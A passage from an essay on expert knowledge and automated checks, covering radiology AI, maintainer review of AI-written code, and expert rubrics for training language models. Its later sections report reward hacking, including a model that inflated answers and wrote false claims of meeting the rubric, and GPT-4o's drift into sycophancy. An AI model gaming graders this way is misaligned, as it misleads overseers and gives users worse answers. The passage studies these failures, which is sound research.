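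One likely reason is that radiologists often lack the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. A breast radiologist learns from the biopsies she orders, but may never hear about a cancer she dismissed. Someone who estimates bone age has no later outcome to learn from.

Some know-how may not improve accuracy. Lebovitz and colleagues show that radiologists value earlier images, patient histories and second opinions, but did not measure whether these make diagnoses more accurate. Radiologists can defend themselves against a malpractice claim by showing that they followed accepted practice, so a habit could persist because it protects the doctor. Earlier images very probably help, since they show whether a shadow is growing. A second opinion may add less if the colleague giving it has already heard the first.

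MASAI tested one such practice, having a second radiologist read each scan. Only one radiologist read the scans of most women in the AI group, and screening missed no more cancers than in the group without AI. But that radiologist had the tool's help, so the trial does not show that one radiologist alone would have done as well. A hospital could test other habits by giving radiologists the same old scans with and without the patient's history, then comparing their answers with what happened to the patient.

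A radiologist's objection should count most when she can point to evidence the tool did not have, such as an old scan showing the same shadow unchanged. When nobody can check the answer, as with bone age, her seniority is a weak reason to prefer her reading to the tool's. A tool that applies one atlas consistently might be better for following a child's growth over several years.

### How to run a local trial

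The managers discovered most of the problems by accident, after the results had surprised them. Another hospital could look for them deliberately.

1. Decide what the tool is for, which errors matter and what score it must reach before anyone sees the results. For the chest tool, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many cases went to the front of the queue.
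2. Ask the developers who or what supplied the labels, and what information the labellers had. The FDA publishes some of this for tools it regulates. In their 2023 article, Lebovitz and colleagues call reluctance to answer a serious red flag.
3. Ask the hospital's own specialists how they would confirm such a diagnosis, and compare their answer with the developers' method.
4. Run the tool on scans from two or three years ago, including poor ones, and compare its answers with later outcomes. Biopsies alone are not enough, because doctors order them only for suspicious cases, so include patients who had none and check whether they became ill. Use plenty of cases: on ten yes-or-no questions, a coin toss has about a 5 per cent chance of scoring at least 80 per cent, but on 100 it has almost none.
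5. If there is no later outcome to use, have several specialists label each scan separately with the full patient record. Keep every answer, and report the unanimous and split cases separately.
6. Give the cases where the tool and the labels disagree to a specialist who does not know which answer came from the tool. Record any information the specialist used that the tool lacked.
7. If the tool passes, compare radiologists working with it and without it, in both accuracy and time.

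Even an accurate AI tool can make the doctors who oversee it worse at their work. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI gave them wrong predictions. Doctors' skills may also fade with disuse. The Decoder reports a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate was 22.4 per cent, down from 28.4 per cent.

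In an interview with Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI executive, recommends tracking how often each radiologist accepts the tool's answers. If a tool misreads five of 100 scans and a radiologist accepts 99 of its answers, that radiologist has accepted at least four mistakes.

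## Open-source software: AI code that passes tests and fails review

A programmer can test new code within seconds, while a radiologist may wait years to find out whether a diagnosis was right. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and offer to change, usually check a proposed change in two ways. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the project's main code.

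The tests are explicit, so anyone can read and rerun them, but they cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that code that passes may still duplicate existing logic, handle errors badly or rest on fragile assumptions. A maintainer may notice these problems because she knows the project's habits, what people have already tried and which parts tend to cause trouble later.

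In an example from Farrag (2026), *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, an AI agent (a model that can read files and run commands on its own) had edited a project's documentation. A reviewer replied that people more commonly used a different function for that job, one in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag found references to existing code outside the change in 6.5 per cent of 92,042 review comments on agents' work. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed many such references. Reviewers' knowledge of a project's conventions is mostly what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Projects leave many of these conventions unwritten, but a maintainer can often name one when she sees a change that breaks it.

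### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the results of tests and review on the same AI-written code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent receives a project's code from before someone fixed the problem, and succeeds if its change passes the tests that came with the human fix.

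METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each change, the maintainers either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready to merge. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI, though they may sometimes have guessed. The maintainers could not run the tests, so METR told them that the code had passed. It also asked them to overlook any failure to write new tests, which favoured the AI.

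METR counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejections. This was probably fair, because when maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. METR concludes that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed.

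Maintainers rejected some code for poor quality, such as wordiness or a failure to follow the project's standards. They rejected other code because it broke existing code or didn't fix the problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, these functional failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections, so the maintainers were not objecting only to style. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 4 Opus did little better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

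### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

A maintainer might reject a good change on a bad day, or because a colleague would have written it differently. To estimate how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of them, or about 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that the human-written changes would score 100 per cent and a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. The automated scores needed no adjustment, because every human-written change passed the tests.

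Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. The average rates in this table follow from the two gaps and the 68 per cent baseline.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before adjustment | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| After adjustment | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

The maintainers accepted 39 per cent of the changes that had passed the tests, or 58 per cent after the adjustment. METR's "roughly half" refers to the other 42 per cent.

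The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the average gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is substantial even at 16 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good code but never accept bad code. Suppose they accept a share *s* of the changes that pass, and wrongly accept a share *b* of the bad ones. The share that is really good is then

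(*s* − *b*) / (0.68 − *b*).

With *s* at 0.394 and *b* at 0, this gives METR's 58 per cent. If maintainers let through one bad change in ten, it falls to 51 per cent. The adjustment therefore somewhat overstates the models' performance if reviewers accept some bad changes as well as reject some good ones.

The maintainers may also have had good reasons for rejecting some of the human-written changes, since the changes were old and projects can raise their standards. A second review of the same 47 changes by different maintainers would help to show how many of the rejections came from inconsistency. If each maintainer accepted changes at random 68 per cent of the time, two of them would agree on only 56 per cent of the changes (0.68² + 0.32²). If they were applying the same newer standard, they would nearly always agree. METR had two reviewers for scikit-learn but divided the changes between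 them, so it did not measure their agreement.

The small number of reviewers also makes the differences between projects hard to interpret. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest's gap may be larger because the project has unusually demanding standards or because its only reviewer was unusually strict.

METR also points out that the agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. It does not claim that the models could not pass review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems, and after one round of comments a maintainer might have merged a change they would otherwise reject.

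An earlier study shows how much work such revisions might take. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of its changes by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and finding none mergeable among four is compatible with a true rate of mergeable changes as high as 53 per cent. The faults are more informative than this rate. All four changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not do the task correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole task.

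### What newer models have changed

The models in both studies are now old. In the March study, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes when tests judged the work, but only half of the 8-minute tasks when maintainers judged it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the March study, doesn't expect such gaps to last. According to The Decoder, he pointed out that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

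Two recent evaluations suggest that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at tasks whose results can be checked, such as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Neither evaluation measured whether a maintainer would merge a model's code.

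In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the same developers with and without Fable 5. The share of their changes merged within a week was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5, with a range from −1.4 to +4.3, so the model may have made no difference.

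But very few of these changes went through the kind of review that METR studied. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the person who proposed the change also merged it 95 per cent of the time, and in 90 per cent nobody else had approved it. Developers typically merged changes within half an hour. More than nine in ten changes were already being merged, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. Hua shows that developers kept about as much of the weaker model's code as of the stronger model's, but doesn't show that an independent maintainer would have judged the two models' code equally good.

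Independent human review is also becoming less common where agents do much of the work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 58 per cent of agents' changes with a recorded review had been reviewed only by other AI agents. The merge rate in such projects may reflect little of what experienced maintainers know.

### Knowledge or taste?

Maintainers can refuse a change without proving that it is bad, much as a harbour pilot can alter course without writing down why. The Kluane hunters had no such power over the sheep quota. Because maintainers have this power, it is important to know whether a rejection protects the project or only the maintainer's preferences.

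METR's results give some evidence that maintainers did not reject changes mainly for small faults. When METR counted a change as successful if maintainers thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being fit to merge, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8. Small faults might explain the part that disappeared, about a third of the gap, but the rest came from changes that maintainers thought needed more substantial work.

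A preference can also become useful knowledge once other people depend on it. A project's choice between two names for a function hardly matters, but if every other file uses one of them, a change that uses the other will confuse people. A maintainer who objects to that change is drawing on knowledge of the project, even though the original choice was a matter of taste. An objection is only taste if ignoring it would not make the code harder for anyone to use or edit later.

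Rejections recorded on GitHub, the website where most open-source projects work, do not reliably show how often AI code passes tests but fails review. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected agent changes and found that only 22 per cent had failed because of the code itself, mostly by failing automated builds or tests. Other changes were unwanted, or went stale while nobody replied. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers cited style in 3.7 per cent of rejections and distrust of AI-written code in 1.8 per cent, but they often gave no reason, so some who disliked AI code may not have said so.

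*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) provides indirect evidence of such dislike. Within the same projects, changes that openly came from an agent were 10.4 points less likely to get merged than human ones, while those from undisclosed agents were only 4.0 points less likely. Prejudice could explain the difference, but so could differences between the agents or the tasks people gave them. A project could test for prejudice directly by showing maintainers the same change with and without a label saying that an agent wrote it. METR's reviewers did not see such a label, so prejudice probably explains little of the gap METR found.

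Another way to separate knowledge from taste is to track what happens to code after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Developers reversed changes by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, at about half the rate for human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for three other agents were no different from the human rate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the modifications to agents' code were corrections. So agents' code does not seem to cause a lot of trouble after it is merged.

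That does not show the rejections were unnecessary. The reviewers may have kept out the worst changes, and no one finds out whether a rejected change would have caused a bug. Radiologists face the same problem when they order biopsies only for suspicious scans. Reversals are also rare, and developers may leave clumsy code in place for years.

Benchmarks made from old problems can avoid this difficulty because the projects' later history already exists. Researchers could add each rejected change to a copy of the old project and run the tests its developers wrote in the following years. If changes that maintainers rejected for quality failed more of these tests than changes they accepted, the maintainers had foreseen real trouble. If both did equally well, some objections might still be about how hard the code is to read. Researchers could examine that by timing how long programmers who had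 seen neither version took to add the same new feature to each.

Agreement between reviewers gives weaker evidence, since maintainers of one project may share a pointless habit just as the St. Georges Bay fishers shared a mistake. It would help to ask experienced programmers from other projects. If they object too, the fault is probably general. If only the project's own maintainers object, they may know something about the project or be defending a local custom, and someone has to ask what they expect to go wrong. Farrag cites a 2016 study by Thongtanunam and colleagues, which found that parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in that code. Reviewers who know the code therefore seem to catch things that others miss, although difficult code may both contain more defects and have fewer people who know it.

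Corrections are again the easiest objections to judge. If a maintainer writes that the code will crash when a list is empty, someone can try an empty list, and the project can keep that as a permanent test. "This duplicates a function we already have" is almost as easy to check. To judge an alarm such as "This feels wrong", projects could easily track how often each maintainer has been right, since the discussions are already public. Projects can also write down reviewers' standards as criteria, but much of the value of review may come from noticing problems no one had thought to list.

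### When the tests are wrong

Tests put some of a maintainer's knowledge into a form anyone can use, but tests can be faulty too. A good test for a repair should fail on the old code and pass on the new. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster and found that most of the tests merged with those changes also passed on the old code.

Other tests reject code that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated these tasks under human supervision, and five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27 per cent of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken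 and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

Many of the broken tasks had tests that demanded details the instructions never mentioned. For example, the instructions might ask for an error message when a file is missing, while the hidden test accepts only the original developer's exact wording. A model that writes a clear message in other words would fail. This happens because developers write tests to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Other tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, this was the fault the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. METR's maintainers kept finding the same kind of fault, and in both cases people noticed it more often than an automated process did.

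The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on this benchmark. If about 30 per cent of its tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that score must have come from broken tasks, even if the models solved every sound one. Weak tests could account for many of those points. A model might also have seen the original fix during training and reproduced details that nobody could have worked out from the instructions.

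Errors from overly strict tests and overly weak tests can cancel out in the total score, as two errors did in the muskox example. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and 50 are good. If strict tests fail 10 of the good changes and weak tests pass 10 of the bad ones, the score is 50 per cent, which is correct even though the tests misjudged 20 changes. A maintainer who reads a sample of both the passes and the failures could find misjudged changes and repair the tests. METR's main comparison covered only the passes. Its maintainers also checked failed changes for 27 problems, but those problems came from a benchmark that people had already screened for overly strict tests.

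## Expert rubrics: written criteria for training and grading language models

Developers can't run tests on a language model's medical or legal answers as they can on code. To get the model to answer such questions well, they need a standard from experts, in a form they can apply to far more answers than any expert will read. They can ask experts which of two answers is better, or ask them to write down what a good answer should contain.

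### One question, two methods

Suppose a parent types "My baby has a fever" and two models reply. One gives a short reply that asks the baby's age and says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care. The other gives a longer reply that also asks the baby's age, advises on fluids, explains how to take a temperature and lists common causes, but never clearly says when to get help.

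In the comparison method, a paediatrician reads both replies and picks the short one, without giving reasons. After collecting many such choices, developers train a reward model, which is a second model that gives each reply a number. If the two replies have the numbers *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the chance that people will pick the first is

1 / (1 + *e*ᵇ⁻ᵃ).

If a reward model gives a short reply a score of 2 and a long one a score of 1, it predicts that people will pick the short one 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Developers then train the language model to write replies that get high scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people can recognise much more easily than define.

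Comparison suits tacit knowledge because the paediatrician doesn't have to explain her choice. But the reward model has no record of why she chose the short reply. If short replies happen to win often, it may give any short reply a high score.

In the other method, physicians write a rubric for the question, and a grading model, usually called a judge, marks which criteria each reply meets. The criteria and points in this table are invented.

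| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says clearly that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Asks how old the baby is | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advises giving fluids | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Names common causes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 12 (57%) | 13 (62%) |

Anyone can see how each reply got its score and that the wrong reply won. Each criterion is reasonable by itself, but three easy ones together are worth more points than the urgent one. The paediatrician knew that good advice on fluids cannot make up for leaving a sick newborn at home, but adding up the points left out that knowledge.

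### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries, with 26 kinds of medical training, contributed to it over a year. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, but never zero, with negative points for things a reply should not contain. The judge decides which criteria the reply meets, and the reply's score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available. If the long reply about the fever had also recommended aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, and the rubric had a 10-point penalty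 for that, its score would have fallen to (13 − 10) / 21, or 14 per cent. A model's overall score is the average across conversations, with a floor of zero.

The judge has to apply the criteria as a physician would. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a reply met one of 34 widely used criteria. Two physicians judged most of the cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of them. They said "met" 77 per cent of the time, so two physicians answering "met" at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35 per cent.

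OpenAI measured its judge, GPT-4.1, by the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". A judge that always said "met" would agree with the physicians 77 per cent of the time but score only about 0.44 on this measure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject. This suggests that the model can apply a criterion about as reliably as another physician, but it doesn't show that the criteria describe good care.

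Differences in how strict physicians were accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. Most of the variation depended on the particular case, or on chance. Physicians disagreed on 28 per cent of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that someone could have supplied, but on only 13 per cent both when the question was clear and when the medicine itself was uncertain. Supplying missing facts, such as a baby's age, might therefore reduce disagreement more than rewording the criteria would, although missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3 per cent of the variation.

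### Checking the criteria

Because the criteria are in writing, other people can check them. *Position* compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later test, with medical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. A language model did the first round of checking, so the paper lowers its estimate of supported criteria from 89 to 86 per cent to allow for errors.

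*GAPS* (2025) objects that physicians wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without giving a clear reason why one matters more than another. A clinical guideline can support a criterion without justifying its weight. For example, it may support both urgent care and fluids for a feverish newborn, but it will not assign 8 points to one and 3 to the other.

The wording of a criterion also affects scores. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines criteria that ask for "at least one of the following". A reply that names one of three warning signs gets full points for such a criterion, but only a third of the points if each sign is a separate item. Splitting these criteria lowered scores by up to 15.9 points in the conversations that had them. Splitting all the criteria that bundled several items did not change the ranking of six models, so a comparison between models may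 be sound even when their percentages should not be taken literally.

Some model judges' verdicts seem to depend little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria and left the replies unchanged, so the verdicts should have reversed too. Gemma's did so in only 17 per cent of cases and LLaMA's in 32 per cent. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many failures.

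### Using rubrics as rewards

Developers can also train a model on its rubric scores. The model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model this way and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The table shows how its score varied with the information the judge was given during training.

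| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics improved the results, and a model could write them about as well as physicians if it had a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic answer-checking for problems that have a definite solution worked better than using either alone.

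### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for it by having three leading models recheck the judge's verdicts. With a weak judge, the three models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the medical model's newly gained points early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

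A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three models rated the trained model's answers higher on 85.8 per cent of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained model's higher on 78.4 per cent when they judged the answers as a whole without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that about 90 per cent of the rubric points rewarded an answer for including something. Experts can list the facts an answer should mention far more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

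*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage from training on rubrics to adding up the rubric points. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, then measured its ordinary HealthBench score and its score on physicians' criteria held out of training, which test whether the reply gets the main decision right for that user. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both held-out criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

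The researchers had also altered the untrained model's answers to see how the reward would change. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. They then tried other ways of using the same criteria.

| Training | Ordinary score | Score on the withheld criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
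| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall rating from the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the invented example, the first two criteria could form one group worth 12 points, and the other three a group worth 9. The short reply would keep its 57 per cent, and the long one would fall to 43 per cent because it missed the urgent advice. In the real experiment, grouping recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Even the best version in the table remained far below the untrained model.

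These results come from training small models and scoring them with judge models rather than clinicians. The harm also depends on the subject, since the same kind of training improved creative and other writing. But some gaming is crude enough for a non-expert to spot. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model whose answers increasingly included claims that they met the rubric, even when they lacked the requested derivation or explanation. The judge could still give these answers high scores.

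### Finding the standard by grading

People who write a rubric in advance have to know their standards before they see any answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people try to do this. A language model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets, and the participants used a tool called EvalGen to choose criteria, grade the results and build automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the results but discovered many of them only by grading, a problem the researchers call criteria drift.

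Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two at first marked down any result containing something that was not a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another participant. One participant gave bad grades to some results they didn't think were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

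This fits Polanyi's view that people learn to judge by working on real cases. But the changes are not necessarily improvements. The two who settled for "most" may have realised that their rule was too strict, or just got used to the model's mistakes. The participants were also programmers doing an exercise with tweets. A physician with twenty years of practice may have firmer standards, although she has probably seen far fewer chatbot replies than patients.

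Later findings on criteria drift are mixed. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts drafted criteria and then looked at a chatbot's answers alongside a judge's ratings. After they had used the chatbot, the criteria needed no major structural changes, so criteria may stabilize once people have seen some real output. By contrast, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, report that auditors at an audit office found inconsistencies in their existing written criteria when they worked with a model's output.

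Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their ratings were only moderately consistent (0.59, where 1 is perfect). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance, and the weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence that individual ratings are unreliable than that the scientists' standards changed.

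Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. Its apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. The correction was uncertain, so the system may have improved a little. They could detect the problem only because they had repeated an idea.

A developer could check whether a grader's standards have drifted or she is just inconsistent by mixing answers she has already graded into her new work without telling her. If her new verdicts differ from the old ones mostly in one direction and she can say what she has learned, the rubric probably needs revising. If they differ in both directions for no clear reason, collecting more verdicts would help more than revising the rubric.

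### What comparison keeps and what it lets in

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of the two methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers judged them. Each lawyer used an expert's rubric on some tasks and compared pairs of answers on others. Lawyers favoured the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time when comparing pairs, and 54.2 per cent of the time when scoring with rubrics, which is barely better than chance. A comparison typically took 1.9 minutes and a rubric score 4.7 minutes.

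Pooling makes this difference much larger. Lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times on each task. If they are right 67 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93 per cent of the time. So the pooled comparisons put the three levels in nearly the right order on most tasks, while the pooled rubric scores did little to help order them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers can recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they find hard to list in advance. This is plausible, but the advantage of comparison was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have the most tacit knowledge. The better answers were also usually longer. The researchers used 300 further comparisons, in which they reversed which answer was longer, to estimate that length was associated with about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over chance.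 Without that share, comparisons would have been right about 56 per cent of the time, close to the rubrics' 54. Some of the length was presumably useful, since a careful legal answer has to deal with exceptions.

*SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, adds that Claude's instructions had raised or lowered every quality together. Real answers also differ in which legal issues they cover, which a rubric records well.

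The length result illustrates the main weakness of unexplained choices, which is that a reward model trained on them learns whatever influenced them, including things the person would disown. Gunjal and colleagues say such models tend to pick up length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who chose. The models can learn to favor flattery in the same way. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which began agreeing with users too much after updates based on preference data. Someone who picks the reply that praises her business plan may sincerely believe she picked the more insightful one, and nobody can delete her preference for praise because it was never written down.

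The best argument for rubrics is that people can read and correct them. If one of HealthBench Professional's criteria contradicts a clinical guideline, a physician can identify that criterion and ask for its removal, and a patient can see what the test rewards. Rubrics are also easy to reuse, because a model can apply them to any number of answers.

Rubrics can also make grading more consistent. *RubricsTree* (2026) reports that breaking general principles into specific yes-or-no criteria raised a judge's agreement with physicians from 0.29 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges with a rubric did not favor longer answers or answers from their own model family. But *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that splitting an overall standard into parts can greatly reduce agreement,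 depending on how complicated the standard is and how the parts are combined.

Some of this consistency comes from leaving out what is hard to agree on. *PRBench* (2025), a test for law and finance, told its experts to write true-or-false criteria on which most readers would agree. This demand for legibility resembles the one that reduced the Kluane hunters' stories to counts. It would be hard to write such criteria for a doctor's sense that a reply will frighten a parent into ignoring it, or for many of the unwritten standards that software maintainers enforce.

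### Remedies under test

Several projects now let experts revise the criteria after seeing what the criteria reward. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians corrected draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, and a rubric was final only when a second, independent physician agreed. *APTER* (2026) keeps the criteria fixed during each training run and makes expert-approved changes between runs, so scores within a run remain comparable. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) starts from experts' open comments on a system's answers and adds a criterion only where the comments reveal a gap.

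Experts may not have to write the criteria themselves. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) has a model infer them from experts' comments on particular passages. Repeated refinement made the rubric cover more of the reference criteria in five of six fields, but it also added slightly more criteria that did not belong. Experts can often say what is wrong with a particular sentence even if they could not have written the general rule. Their comments may therefore capture some knowledge that a list written in advance would miss, though the method still misses faults they cannot put into words.

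Other remedies make the rubric harder to game. *OPD Before RL* requires the judge to quote the passage that earns each point, and gives no credit if the passage is missing or is only a heading. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training. Neither method can help when a bad answer has legitimately earned its points.

Developers can keep an overall expert verdict beside the rubric and never train on it. An expert compares answers from before and after training without seeing the criteria. If she prefers the old ones while the rubric score rises, that is an alarm in the sense used earlier. Thirty comparisons can be enough, and would take about an hour at the lawyers' pace. Suppose experts preferred the untrained model 78 per cent of the time, as the judge models did in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment. They would then have about a 96 per cent chance of choosing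 it at least 20 times out of 30. If the two models were equally good, that would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Some of the pairs should have answers of similar length, or the bias towards long answers will return.

Developers can also keep a record of experts' disagreements. The three physicians in *ClinAlign* were unanimous on only 55 per cent of the questions and split two to one on the rest. If a developer records only the majority view, training treats the third physician as mistaken. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the verdicts, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. In their data, only two physicians gave a verdict in 94 per cent of HealthBench's cases, so a split has no majority and doesn't show whether one of them made a mistake. Five or more verdicts on a smaller set of difficult cases would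 be more useful, along with a note from each physician on what further fact would change their mind.

The most ambitious proposal is to record knowledge that experts never express as a criterion or a choice between answers. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, wants AI systems to follow experts over long periods, record their early sense that something is going wrong, and later ask them whether the system interpreted that sense correctly. Yuan has not tested the idea. A fair test would compare the warnings with what happened next, rather than rely on whether the experts thought the system had understood them.

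## Nurses, emergency doctors and child-welfare screeners: reading expert knowledge from what people do

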